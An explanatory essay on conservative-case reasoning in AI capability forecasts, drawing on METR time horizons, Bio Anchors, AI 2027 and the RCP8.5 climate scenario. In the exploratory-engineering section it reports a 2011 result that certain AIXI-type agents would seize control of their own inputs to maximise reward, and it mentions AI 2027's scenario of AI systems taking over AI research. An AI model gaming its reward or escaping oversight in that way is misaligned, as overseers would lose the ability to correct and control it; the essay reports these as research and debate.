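# Conservative-Case Scenarios in Long-Range Forecasts of AI Capability

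## What a conservative-case forecast is

A conservative-case forecast is a test of whether a claim about the future holds under assumptions less favourable to it than the forecaster's best guess. In AI forecasting, the claim is usually about what AI systems will be able to do by a certain year, or how much they will contribute to research. The forecaster assumes that something that has been growing quickly, such as the computing power companies use for training, will grow more slowly or stop growing, and then checks whether the claim still holds.

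Suppose that AI systems need an eightfold increase in some measured quantity to reach a certain capability, and a forecaster claims they will reach it within five years. The quantity has been doubling every year. Five more years at that pace would multiply it by 2⁵ = 32, four times the required increase. A sceptic doubts that the pace will last, so the forecaster tries growth of 1.6x a year instead. That gives 1.6⁵, or about 10.5, which is still more than eight, so the claim holds at the slower pace too.

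The projection at 2x a year is the *central case*, which uses the forecaster's best-guess assumptions. The projection at 1.6x is the *conservative case*. The *break-even value* is the value of an assumption at which the claim stops holding. Here it is the growth rate g for which g⁵ = 8, so g = 8^(1/5), or about 1.52x a year. The *margin* is the difference between the conservative-case value and the break-even value, which here is 1.6 − 1.52 = 0.08.

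| | Growth per year | Growth over five years | Doubling time | Years to reach eightfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central case | 2x | 32x | 12 months | 3.0 |
| Conservative case | 1.6x | 10.5x | 17.7 months | 4.4 |
| Break-even | 1.52x | 8x | 20 months | 5.0 |

The margin in this example is thin. If the forecaster had assumed 1.5x a year instead of 1.6x, the total would have been 7.6 and the claim would have failed. Which rate is suitably cautious is a matter of judgement, so readers learn little from being told that a claim survived a conservative case unless they also know the break-even value.

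In the example, the central case is also a *trend extrapolation*, a projection of a measured quantity at its past rate of change. Central cases are often trend extrapolations, but they don't have to be. A forecaster who expects chip supplies to tighten will include the resulting slowdown in the central case, so the conservative case must be even slower.

### What capability forecasts measure

Many forecasts use benchmark scores. A benchmark is a fixed set of test problems, and the score is the share that a model solves. Scores are easy to compare, but they have a ceiling, and models now reach it quickly. FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, went from release to saturation in just over a year, according to *Will we have AGI by 2030?* by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours (updated October 2026). Once models solve nearly all the problems, the score can barely rise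 even if their capability keeps improving.

The *time horizon* measures AI capability as the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes with a stated probability, usually 50% or 80%. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure at METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR timed skilled people on software and research tasks, gave the same tasks to AI models, and fitted a curve of success rate against task length for each model. The length at which the curve crosses 50% is that model's 50% time horizon. From 2019 to early 2025, the horizon's *doubling time* (the time it takes to double) was about seven months, or growth of about 3.3x a year. A model's horizon is much shorter when the required success rate is higher. 80,000 Hours puts the best models of September 2026 above 16 hours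 at a 50% success rate and at about three hours at 80%.

Other forecasters try to measure research effort, or how much AI systems add to human researchers' work. *Human parity* is the point at which AI systems together contribute as much research effort as human researchers do. Research effort is the hardest of these quantities to observe, and most of the evidence concerns coding. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that 80,000 Hours cites, estimates that AI tools have made coders at AI companies about twice as productive. But coding is only part of research. If it takes up half of a researcher's working time, a tenfold speed-up in coding slightly less than doubles total output, because the other half of the work is no faster.

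### What drives the forecasts

Behind the measured capability stand inputs, and most conservative cases work by slowing one of them.

*Training compute* is the number of computing operations used to train a model. For leading models, it has grown by more than 4x a year in the era of deep learning, the technique behind current AI systems. 80,000 Hours breaks that rate into growth in spending (2.5x a year), faster chips (1.3x) and chips better adapted to AI work (another 1.3x), which multiply to about 4.2x. Forecasters can use this breakdown to build cautious cases. If spending stopped growing but chips kept improving, training compute would still rise by about 1.7x a year.

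*Algorithmic efficiency* describes how little compute a developer needs to reach a given level of performance. 80,000 Hours estimates that it improves 3x a year, so matching last year's performance now takes a third of the compute. *Effective compute* is training compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since a reference date. If training compute grows 4x a year and algorithmic efficiency grows 3x, effective compute grows 12x a year.

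*Inference compute* is the computing power used to run trained models. A company can use it to run more copies of a model or to let each copy work longer on a problem. 80,000 Hours gives a growth rate of 3x a year for all AI compute, including both training and inference. If that rate held and the compute used in individual training runs kept growing at 4x a year, those runs would take up an ever larger share of the total, which cannot continue indefinitely. A long-range central case should therefore already include some slowdown in training compute, unless growth in the total speeds up.

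Capability can also feed back into the inputs. In a *software feedback loop*, AI systems improve AI software, which yields better AI systems without more hardware. When compute growth stops, a forecast that includes this loop behaves quite differently from one that leaves it out.

### Why long-range forecasts need the device

Because growth compounds, a modest difference in rates leads to a large difference in long-range projections. In the toy example, the central rate is 1.25 times the conservative one, so the two projections differ by a factor of 3 after five years and more than 9 after ten.

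The best-known forecast of the early 2020s shows how much a forecast's assumptions can matter. In 2020 the researcher Ajeya Cotra published Bio Anchors, a model that estimated how much compute it would take to train a transformative AI system (one that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did). It based this on biological quantities such as the computing capacity of the human brain, then estimated when a developer could afford that much compute. The 2026 essay *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* reports that John Crox later compared the model's assumptions with data for 2020 to 2025. Cotra had assumed that effective compute would grow by 3.6x a year, but it grew by about 10.7x a year, a difference that compounds to a factor of more than 200 over five years. When Crox put the measured rates into a successor model by Tom Davidson, its date for artificial general intelligence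 (AGI, roughly AI that matches people across most cognitive work) moved from 2043 to 2030.

Most of that error came from a single input. Cotra had assumed that algorithmic efficiency would improve by about 30% a year, and it improved by about 200%. Her main source had found that the required compute halved every 16 months, an improvement of roughly 70% a year. She deliberately assumed slower progress than that, partly because the source had studied narrow tasks that researchers could optimise directly. She was open about her reasoning, and it was reasonable. But it put a cautious adjustment inside the central case, and readers who take the headline date for a neutral best guess will not see it. Forecasters can guard against this by keeping the conservative case separate from the central one.

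Past data are also scarce. Kwa and colleagues fitted their trend to about a dozen leading models. Only seven of those date from 2024 and 2025, so the team has low confidence in the faster trend those seven suggest. Forecasters have no track record on AGI because nobody can score them on an event that has not happened, as Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) point out in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND review that language models largely drafted and the human authors checked. Skill at short, well-specified questions may not carry over to AGI.

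Readers disagree about the central case. Sarma and colleagues find that people with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions, from AGI in the late 2020s to AGI in the 2050s or later. A forecaster who argues only from the central case will persuade those who already share it. Someone who thinks 2x a year is far too fast may still accept 1.6x, and if the claim holds at 1.6x, the disagreement over the central case doesn't affect it.

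Karnofsky's *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* (2021) is an early statement of this idea. He conceded most of the criticisms of Cotra's model, agreeing that it treats compute as the only serious obstacle, leaves out training data, and assumes a way of building transformative AI that developers will almost certainly not use. He still thought it useful for setting limits on reasonable opinion. Under the model's projections, developers could by 2060 afford training runs about as large as anyone could imagine needing, and would have decades before then to work on the other obstacles. He therefore put the chance of transformative AI by 2060 at about 50%, and had trouble seeing how anyone could defend a figure below 25%. At the other extreme, he had little sympathy for anyone who put the chance by 2036 above 50%.

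Cotra's report also contains an explicit conservative case. *Red teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines* reports that her median date for transformative AI was 2050 in her best guess, 2040 in her aggressive estimate and 2090 in her conservative estimate, which gives a 60% chance by 2100. Under her best guess, transformative AI is therefore more likely than not by 2060. Under her conservative estimate it is not, though it is still more likely than not by the end of the century.

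### Scenarios and probabilistic forecasts

Cotra's conservative estimate consists of probabilities. Many other cautious projections contain none, and a reader needs to know which sort is on the table.

A *scenario* is a coherent description of one possible course of events. The IPCC (2023), the United Nations panel on climate change, says scenarios rest on consistent assumptions about driving forces such as prices and the pace of technological change, and calls them "neither predictions nor forecasts". The UK government's *AI 2030 Scenarios Report* describes its own five scenarios the same way. A probabilistic forecast, such as Karnofsky's 50% by 2060, states how likely an outcome is.

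The toy example can be read either way, and the reading changes how much we learn from the claim holding at 1.6x. If 1.6x is the tenth percentile of the forecaster's probability distribution over future growth rates, the claim has at least a 90% chance of being true by the forecaster's own estimate, because every higher rate also carries the quantity past eightfold. If 1.6x instead describes a world in which a chip shortage holds the industry back, the claim holds in that world and in any with faster growth, but the same arithmetic gives no idea of how likely a worse shortage would be.

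A set of scenarios is not a probability distribution. Five scenarios do not each have a one-in-five chance, and progress could be slower than in the slowest of them. Authors can attach probabilities, however. 80,000 Hours very roughly gives 40% to a fast scenario, 30% to a medium one and 30% to everything else, including a long one, and admits that these numbers can move by 25 percentage points depending on the day.

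For some purposes, the missing probability matters little. Sarma and colleagues recommend that governments use AGI forecasts much as defence planners use contingencies, preparing for what is plausible and consequential without first determining how likely it is. But someone who wants evidence that a claim is true needs at least a rough idea of how much of the plausible range lies below the break-even value.

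### The forms a conservative case takes

Forecasters build conservative cases in several ways, and three of them account for most of the examples in this field.

One kind of conservative-case forecast is a statistical lower bound on a trend. The forecaster fits a line to past measurements, works out how slow the true trend could be given the noise in the data, and projects forward at that slower rate. Kwa and colleagues do this for time horizons. The probability attached to such a bound accounts only for the errors that the statistics cover, and Kwa and colleagues' statistics don't cover future changes in the trend.

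Another kind of conservative-case forecast models how capability depends on compute, efficiency and researchers, then slows the growth of one or more of them. 80,000 Hours sketches an informal version. If the supply of chip-making machines limited growth in world chip production to 20% a year from 2029, and chips became 30% more efficient each year, AI compute would grow by only about 50% a year, and progress that used to take two years would probably take three to five. If growth in the research workforce also slowed sharply, the same progress might take five to seven years. A model of this kind shows which assumption slows progress and lets readers substitute a different one, but any error in the assumed relation between inputs and capability carries over into the forecast.

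The last is a written slow-progress scenario. In "Slow Burn", one of five scenarios in the UK government's more recent *AI Scenarios 2030*, progress slows and AI outperforms humans at only a minority of cognitive tasks by 2030. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026), written for the OECD, presents four scenarios of how AI innovation might advance or slow down. A written scenario can include factors that equations usually omit, such as public trust or a breakdown in international cooperation. But it seldom contains a number that a reader could lower until the claim fails, so the reader has to guess the break-even value and therefore the margin.

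## What makes an assumption conservative

A conservative case can be a statistical lower bound, a model with slower inputs, or a written slow-progress scenario. A forecaster who uses any of these to defend a claim is making the same argument.

1. The claim holds in S.
2. The real course of events will be no less favourable to the claim than S in any respect that matters.
3. Making those respects more favourable never makes the claim false.

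So the claim holds.

The argument is valid. If premise 2 is true, reality differs from S only by improvements, and if premise 3 is true, no improvement can make a claim that holds in S false. Unlike most real forecasts, the toy example of eightfold growth in five years depends only on the growth rate. S is growth of 1.6x a year, and a higher rate can only bring the eightfold increase sooner.

Premise 1 relies on the arithmetic fact that 1.6⁵ is more than eight, but also on the assumption that an eightfold increase is enough for the capability. If AI systems really need a twelvefold increase, the claim fails even in S. The forecaster can treat the requirement as one more assumption and set it cautiously too, at ten, say. That works for a doubtful number, but less well when the doubt is about the structure of the model, for example whether any amount of compute is enough without some idea that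 nobody has had yet. The best a forecaster can do then is test the claim in several models that rest on different principles and report which of them support it.

Premise 2 is hard to check because nobody can list every respect that matters. Forecasters put cautious values on the few inputs in their models and leave out wars, export controls and investment crashes. For example, a projection that halves compute growth is still optimistic if it leaves out the possibility of a war over Taiwan, where most advanced chips come from. But the premise is also stronger than the conclusion needs, because reality can be worse than S in one respect if it is better by enough in another. Suppose that in S training compute and algorithmic efficiency each grow 2x a year, so effective compute grows 4x. If training compute actually grows only 1.2x but efficiency grows 3.5x, effective compute still grows 4.2x.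 A wide margin can therefore make up for factors the forecaster forgot. Forecasters can only guess how wide the margin should be, and premise 2 becomes a matter of probability.

Premise 3 fails when an improvement in one respect makes another worse, though it looks the safest of the three. For example, in *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and others, AI systems take over AI research and become superintelligent (far better than people at nearly every intellectual task) by 2028. In March 2027, the leading company uses 6% of its compute to run 200,000 automated coders and 25% for experiments. A reviewer in Inference Magazine objects that experiments are the bottleneck in AI research, and would rather use the same compute for about 33,000 coders and a fifth more experiment hardware. If the reviewer is right, adding coders can slow research down by taking compute away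 from experiments.

A forecaster can often choose a variable for which a more favourable start would not make the claim false. Total compute is an example, because a company can always leave the extra idle, so having more need not slow it down. Reactions are harder to deal with. Faster progress might alarm governments into stopping it, in which case a more favourable start would make the claim false. The forecaster can instead claim only that developers will reach the capability if no government stops them, which is safer but less informative.

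### The direction depends on the claim

An assumption is conservative only relative to a particular claim, and only if it makes that claim harder to support. Consider the claim that "we have four years to prepare" for the eightfold increase. It holds if growth is slow, at 1.6x a year, because the increase then takes 4.4 years. But at the best-guess rate of 2x, the increase takes 3.0 years and the claim is false. Slow growth favors this claim, so a fair test would use a rate above 2x. At 2.5x a year, there would be only 2.3 years to prepare.

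The same reversal happens between two claims about real AI systems: "AI will do month-long tasks by 2030" (tasks that take a skilled person a month) and "we have ten years to prepare" for such systems.

| Assumption | "AI will do month-long tasks by 2030" | "We have ten years to prepare" |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute stops growing | Cautious | Incautious |
| No software feedback loop | Cautious | Incautious |
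| A strong software feedback loop | Incautious | Cautious |

A compute halt removes one source of progress, so it counts against the first claim and in favour of the second. If companies stop enlarging their training runs but keep buying chips, they can still give each model more inference compute, so a strict test of the first claim would freeze inference compute as well. A planner relying on the ten years should instead test them against compute growth faster than the central case.

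The software feedback loop is harder to classify, because its strength partly depends on compute. The *AI 2027* review quotes an estimate by Sholto Douglas, who worked on Google DeepMind's Gemini models, that the Gemini programme would be maybe five times faster with ten times more compute. If research speed follows a power law, the exponent is log 5 / log 10, or about 0.7, and doubling compute makes research about 1.6x as fast. That gain disappears if compute stops growing. A forecaster who freezes compute but estimates the loop's strength from years of rapid compute growth is combining a cautious assumption with a generous one. Readers then can't tell from the label "conservative" whether the case as a whole is unfavourable to the claim.

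### Quantiles, worst cases, medians and modest forecasts

People often use "conservative" for other kinds of forecast, including lower quantiles, such as a growth rate that the forecaster thinks actual growth has a 10% chance of falling below. A quantile requires a probability distribution, but a conservative case doesn't. Whether a low quantile is conservative also depends on the claim being tested. Assuming tenth-percentile growth makes it harder to support "month-long tasks by 2030" but easier to support "ten years to prepare". A forecaster may reasonably use a quantile to choose a conservative value for one input, but the chance that several inputs all fall at or below their tenth percentiles is usually much less than 10%.

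A worst case is the least favourable course of events that anyone thinks possible. It would include a nuclear war, so almost no claim about AI in 2030 would hold in it, and failing there is little evidence against a claim. A median forecast is as likely to be too high as too low, so a claim that only just holds at the median has about an even chance of being true, with no margin for error.

Other forecasts are merely modest: they seem restrained compared with what other people expect. Forecasting research often recommends damping a trend, which means letting its growth taper off, because this tends to make forecasts more accurate. Damping improves the central case but doesn't make it conservative.

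*AI 2027* shows how the word "conservative" can mislead. A review in Inference Magazine quotes one of the scenario's authors calling it "a conservative position where the trends don't change, nobody does an insane thing". The reviewer asks how anyone can call the scenario conservative while believing that AI could end the world in 2028.

Because growth compounds, a fast outcome doesn't by itself show that the assumptions were generous, but the reviewer has a good case that these were. The forecast assumed that the doubling time of AI time horizons would keep shrinking, so that during 2026 systems would go from four-hour tasks to tasks of two years and seven months. That is a change in the trend, and it favors early superintelligence. The forecast also assumed that automated coders would make AI research five times faster, while the reviewer's own range is 1.2 to 3 times. Lifland's 80% confidence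 interval for how long it would take to make such coders cheap and fast enough ran from one month to four years. A conservative case for early superintelligence would have used something close to four years.

The author seems to have meant that the scenario contains no lucky breakthroughs or reckless decisions, which is a different property. According to a LessWrong summary of an interview with Kokotajlo and his co-author Scott Alexander, the aim was to be as accurate as possible. That makes *AI 2027* a central case for the claim that superintelligence arrives by 2028. The reviewer, who thinks the superhuman coder could arrive at any time from 2027 to 2035, calls the scenario's date for it aggressive. Yet the same scenario could serve as a conservative case for the claim that safeguards will be ready in time, because fast progress counts against that claim.

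### Exploratory engineering

The habit of arguing from unfavourable assumptions is older than AI forecasting. K. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, coined the term *exploratory engineering* for the study of what future devices could do under the known laws of physics. *My Critique Of Drexler*, on Overcoming Bias, quotes him describing its subject as "the timeless implications of known physical law", as opposed to the consequences of human actions. Drexler's example is Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, who worked out that rockets could leave the Earth long before anyone could build one. Drexler applied the approach to molecular machines in *Nanosystems* (1992).

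Exploratory engineering gives a lower bound. If a design works on paper with mediocre materials and generous allowances for error, later engineers with better materials can do at least as well. Rockets show how this goes. By Tsiolkovsky's equation, the speed a rocket gains is

Δv = vₑ × ln(m₀/m₁),

where vₑ is the speed of the exhaust, m₀ the mass before the engine burns its fuel and m₁ the mass afterwards. Reaching orbit takes roughly 9.5 km/s, including losses to gravity and air. Suppose an engineer in 1910 doesn't know how good rocket engines will become. She assumes an exhaust speed of 3 km/s, well below what the best chemical fuels allow, and three stages, each of which burns fuel until a fifth of the mass at ignition remains. Each stage adds 3 × ln 5, or about 4.8 km/s, so the three together give 14.5 km/s. The break-even exhaust speed is about 2 km/s. She has not predicted which fuel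 people will use, who will build the rocket or when. Because the margin is 1 km/s, her conclusion stands for any engine that does better than 2, and she doesn't need the prediction.

*Exploratory Engineering in AI* (Muehlhauser and Hibbard, 2014) lists further precedents. The physicist Richard Feynman argued in 1959 that physical law would allow people to write a whole encyclopaedia on the head of a pin, and in 2007 Israeli scientists printed the Hebrew Bible on an area smaller than a pinhead. Several years before anyone built a mechanical computer, Alan Turing described what such machines could and could not do. These are good examples, but they are all successes, so they don't show how often a design that works on paper goes wrong.

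Muehlhauser and Hibbard then extended the idea to AI, and admitted that this stretched Drexler's definition. They looked at variants of AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every possible action in every possible universe and picks the action with the highest expected reward. Other researchers had proved results about such agents. In 2011, for instance, Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau showed that several kinds would seize control of their own inputs to maximise reward. Such results describe how a class of agents would behave if built, but don't predict when anyone will build them. Muehlhauser and Hibbard accepted that the models might never lead to useful designs.

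The method is much weaker when a forecast includes a date. Premise 2 is nearly safe for a device, because the question is what later engineers *could* build, and engineers who know more than their predecessors can still build the old design. But a claim that AI will reach some level by 2030 also depends on what people choose to do, and they may do less than they could. Drexler excluded human choices from exploratory engineering, but a forecaster of research progress has to include them.

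Premise 1 is also weaker for AI forecasts. The rocket equation follows from Newton's laws, whereas the relation between research inputs and AI progress is a curve that forecasters fit to a few years of data. In the interview that Inference Magazine quotes, Douglas says that researchers never know whether a trend will hold at larger scales, and that changes that help small models can harm large ones. A forecaster who is worried about her margin also has to weaken the claim or move the date, because she can't add researchers to the world the way an engineer can add a fourth stage to a rocket.

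Some of the method carries over. Developers can copy a model they have already trained and run the copies on existing chips, so a projection of what they could do with those copies is fairly close to the rocket example. A projection that algorithmic efficiency will keep improving is further from it, even if the assumed rate is only a third of the past rate, because it depends on discoveries that nobody has made. Nick Szabo argues in *Theoretical Applied Science* that projections of more than 50 years are worthless if they ignore exploratory engineering, but he concedes that many people have a low opinion of it.

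### How RCP8.5 became "business as usual"

In climate research, many readers came to treat an unfavourable scenario, RCP8.5, as a forecast. It is one of four Representative Concentration Pathways, which give climate modellers standard courses for greenhouse gas concentrations to 2100. The 8.5 is the extra heating at the end of the century, in watts per square metre. RealClimate's *Scenarios, schmenarios…* (2026) recounts that in 2007 the IPCC wanted a set of pathways that spanned the published literature, and that modellers needed a low, a middle and a high one.

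The creators of RCP8.5, the high scenario, meant it to reflect the 90th percentile of baseline scenarios, which are scenarios without climate policy, according to Hausfather's *An assessment of current policy scenarios over the 21st century*. The median baseline had heating of about 7 watts per square metre and warming of about 4°C, against about 4.5°C in RCP8.5. The creators also wrote that "no likelihood or preference is attached" to any of the scenarios, according to Carbon Brief's *The high-emissions ‘RCP8.5’ global warming scenario*. *High radiative forcing climate scenario relevance analyzed with a ten-million-member ensemble* (Sarofim, Smith and colleagues, 2024) explains that the 90th percentile did not imply a 10% chance of the world exceeding RCP8.5, because researchers had not designed the published scenarios to be equally likely.

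Many researchers nevertheless called the pathway "business as usual". *A framework for experimental scenarios of global change in marine systems*, a paper about coral reef experiments, uses that label. According to RealClimate, consultants and banks treated later projections of the same kind as real predictions. In *Emissions – the 'business as usual' story is misleading* (2020), Hausfather and Peters asked their colleagues to stop presenting the worst case as the most likely outcome.

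RCP8.5 is a cautious assumption for some claims and not for others. An engineer who wants to know whether a sea wall will hold can reasonably test it against very high emissions. But the same pathway is a generous assumption for the claim that climate policy will prevent a great deal of damage, because policy seems to achieve more when the world without it looks worse. Pielke (2026), in *RCP8.5 is Officially Dead*, makes this point about the pathway's newest successor, a scenario called High. He quotes its designers as saying that High is neither business as usual nor the no-policy reference for the other scenarios, and concludes that researchers can't measure the effect of climate policy by comparing High with them.

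Emissions also grew more slowly than in the high scenarios. *Worst-case emissions projections are already off track* (CU Boulder, 2020) describes a study by Matthew Burgess and colleagues that compared the scenarios with data for 2005 to 2017 and found that income per person had grown less than expected while coal use declined. *The debate over the United Nations’ energy emissions projections* (Wheeling, 2020) reports another problem that Burgess noticed in SSP5-8.5, the later version of RCP8.5. Average income exceeds $120,000 in every region by 2100, although other studies suggest that so much warming would leave large parts of the tropics almost uninhabitable. Growth raises emissions, but past some point the damage from those emissions would reduce growth. The designers had a reason to leave the damage out, since other researchers use the scenario to estimate it. Even so, a forecaster who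 separately takes each assumption to its extreme can end up describing a world that could not exist.

In *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)* (April 2026), Van Vuuren, O’Neill and colleagues judged that emissions as high as those in SSP5-8.5 "have become implausible", citing cheaper renewable energy, climate policy and recent emission trends. They called plausibility a subjective judgement and gave no probabilities for their new scenarios.

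Several scientists dispute the claim that RCP8.5 was a misread worst case. *RCP8.5 tracks cumulative CO2 emissions* (Schwalm, Glendon and Duffy, 2020) found that the pathway was within 1% of total historical emissions and best matched emissions to mid-century under current and stated policies. Hausfather and Peters objected that lower pathways fitted fossil fuel emissions better. In their *Reply to Hausfather and Peters*, Schwalm and colleagues continued to use total emissions, which include emissions from land-use change. The climate responds to total emissions, but fossil fuel emissions are more useful for forecasting energy use. Michael Mann, a climate scientist, also criticised Hausfather and Peters in *The STORY about the ‘business as usual’ story is misleading* (2020). Pielke quotes Chris Field, a former co-chair of an IPCC working group, and Marcia McNutt, president of the US National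 Academy of Sciences, who in 2021 still defended describing RCP8.5 as a business-as-usual pathway without climate policies.

RealClimate disputes a different part of the account, that the new scenarios are an admission of error. Modellers replace their scenarios in every round of research, and the high ones had legitimate uses. Even under RCP8.5, for example, models of the Greenland ice sheet simulated less melting than observers had measured, so an exaggerated input may have brought their results closer to reality. President Trump went further in May 2026, declaring that the UN's "top climate committee" had admitted that RCP8.5 was wrong. McSweeney, Keating and Hausfather replied in Carbon Brief's *Factcheck* (2026) that the IPCC neither developed the scenario nor made any such admission.

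Researchers also disagree about why the high pathway became implausible. Van Vuuren and colleagues credit renewables and policy, but Pielke rejects that explanation. Hausfather thinks the question is largely unanswerable because it depends on what would have happened otherwise. He adds that in the late 2000s many researchers expected about 4°C of warming by 2100, and that a 2008 paper Pielke co-wrote criticised the baseline scenarios of the day for assuming too much spontaneous decarbonisation. Even with a lower ceiling on emissions, the warming that made RCP8.5 alarming remains possible. Under the new High scenario, warming could still exceed 4°C by 2100 if the climate proves more sensitive than expected, according to IAMC's *Scenarios for CMIP7*, an explainer from a consortium of the modellers who build such scenarios.

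## Trend extrapolation and its slow end

When the conservative case is a statistical lower bound on a trend, the hard part is deciding which errors to allow for. METR's time horizon is a good trend to study because METR has published its method and error bars and discussed many of the objections.

### Fitting the line

Kwa and colleagues worked in two steps. For each model they first fitted the curve

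p = σ(β × (log h − log t)),

where p is the model's chance of success on a task that takes a skilled person time t, h is the model's 50% time horizon, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The number β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of about 110 minutes. If its β were 0.86, it would complete 80% of 22-minute tasks and about 19% of ten-hour tasks.

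They then plotted the logarithm of each horizon against the model's release date and drew a straight line through the points. A straight line on a logarithmic scale means exponential growth. The slope of their line gave a doubling time of 207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days.

Kwa and colleagues extrapolate to a target of one month of work, or 167 hours, which they chose partly because new employees often begin to produce value after about that long. The target is 91 times o3's horizon, so reaching it from there takes log₂ 91 ≈ 6.5 doublings. At 207 days per doubling, that is 3.7 years from o3's release in April 2025, or December 2028. The paper's central estimate is half a year later, in mid-2029, because it starts from the fitted line, which was at only about an hour when o3 came out, well below o3's own horizon.

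The paper's 80% interval for when AI will do month-long software tasks runs from mid-2028 to mid-2030, although its introduction gives mid-2031 as the later end. Kwa and colleagues obtained such ranges by randomly perturbing their data 10,000 times and refitting the line each time. The fits seldom gave a doubling time much longer than eight months. By this test, the forecast that AI will do month-long software tasks by the end of 2031 holds even in a conservative case.

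### What the interval leaves out

The interval covers noise in the tasks, the runs, the choice of models and the human timings. It excludes future changes in the trend and doubts about whether the tasks resemble real work, which Kwa and colleagues consider the larger part of their uncertainty.

How much doubts about realism matter depends on whether they concern the level of the trend or its slope. If horizons on real work are shorter than measured but double just as fast, the forecast is delayed by a fixed amount. The table shows that delay for several ways in which the measured horizon could overstate the models' ability, assuming a doubling time of 207 days in each case.

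| Reason the target may be further away | Factor | Extra doublings | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| The job needs 80% reliability instead of 50% | 4–6x | 2.0–2.6 | 1.1–1.5 years |
| All measured horizons are ten times too long | 10x | 3.3 | 1.9 years |
| A "month" means a month for someone who knows the code | 5–18x | 2.3–4.2 | 1.3–2.4 years |
| The work requires using a computer by sight | 40–100x | 5.3–6.6 | 3.0–3.8 years |

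The third row comes from an experiment on METR's own software. Outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the code's maintainers to fix problems, and AI performance matched predictions based on the contractors' times. The factor in the last row comes from a later note for METR by one of the paper's main authors. None of these delays exceeds four years, so a forecaster who badly misjudges the level can still get the decade roughly right.

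A slower rate of improvement would delay the forecast more. If the doubling time on real work were twice as long, the 6.5 doublings counted from o3 would take 7.4 years instead of 3.7, and later targets would be delayed even further. Kwa and colleagues checked for slower improvement by rating their tasks for "messiness", such as limited resources or a changing environment. Models did worse on the messier tasks, but they improved at a similar rate on messier and less messy tasks.

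Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that the slope differs too. He reports that the length of real research tasks that AI could complete with 80% success inside OpenAI grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. This is more direct evidence than a messiness score, but it covers four months at one company. Naam also thinks benchmark designers tend to select clear-cut tasks because they need to score success automatically.

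METR's newer tasks partly address this. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) gives an update on capabilities relevant to AI research. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review, METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks and found that some capabilities were still growing exponentially. But when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. Claims about well-specified software tasks are therefore better supported than claims about research as a whole.

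### The choice of window

The doubling time also depends on which years the forecaster includes. In January 2026, METR (2026) re-estimated the trend with a larger set of tasks. The horizon had doubled every 196 days over the full series since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. A few months later, METR estimated the horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, at 16 hours or more. A work-month is 10.4 times as long as 16 hours, a difference of about 3.4 doublings.

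| Models included | Doubling time | From 16 to 167 hours | Date, counting from spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | about 665 days | Early 2028 |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | about 440 days | Mid-2027 |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | about 300 days | Early 2027 |

Even the slowest of these dates is earlier than mid-2028, the start of the 2025 paper's interval. The starting point is uncertain, however. Sixteen hours was a lower bound at the edge of the task suite, and METR warned on its tracker page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that it could not reliably measure anything longer with the tasks it then had. Starting from a lower bound is cautious, but the estimates just below it are also imprecise. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which reproduces METR's data, lists Claude Opus 4.6 at 12 hours with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 60.6 hours. At 131 days per doubling,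 reaching a work-month would take about 650 days from the bottom of that range and about 190 from the top.

Changing the measurements can affect the trend as much as changing the window of dates. The doubling time since 2023 was 165 days on METR's older task suite and 131 days on its newer one. The newer suite made the trend steeper because it lowered the time-horizon estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%.

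*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) drops the assumption behind METR's curve that a task's difficulty for AI rises steadily with the logarithm of the time people need for it. It re-estimates the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and finds that difficulty hardly rises across tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes, but rises almost steadily elsewhere. Extending a horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Leading models crossed part of the easier range in 2023 and 2024, so lines fitted to those years may overstate how fast horizons will grow on longer tasks. This is a reason to prefer a doubling time longer than 89 days when testing whether AI will soon be able to complete month-long tasks.

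Armstrong, Green and Graefe (2015), in *Golden rule of forecasting*, advise using the longest series of valid and relevant data, partly because forecasters who can choose the starting year can influence the answer. In one study they cite, a model predicted rising fertility when fitted to 5 years of data and falling fertility when fitted to 30. A forecaster following this rule would use the 196-day rate. But forecasters can disagree about which data are valid and relevant, and one who thinks developers began training models differently in 2024 will see the earlier data as describing a different process.

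### Errors that accumulate

Kwa and colleagues' regression treats each model's distance from the line as a separate accident. If progress is disappointing one year, the forecast still expects it to return to the same line. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, reject that assumption. They describe technological improvement as a *random walk with drift*:

yₜ = yₜ₋₁ + μ + nₜ.

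Here yₜ is the logarithm of the quantity in year t, μ is its average yearly change (the drift), and nₜ is a random shock with standard deviation K. A bad year permanently lowers the starting point for the next one. To forecast τ years ahead, the forecaster takes the latest value and adds τ times the average change over the past m years. The expected squared error, in units of the estimated K², is

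Ξ(τ) = (m − 1)/(m − 3) × (τ + τ²/m).

The τ inside the bracket is the error from accumulated shocks, which would remain even if the forecaster knew the drift exactly. The τ²/m term is the error from misestimating the drift, which grows with every year of the forecast. The fraction in front accounts for having to estimate K as well. When the estimates are based on six yearly changes, the typical error ten years out is 4.8 times the error one year out.

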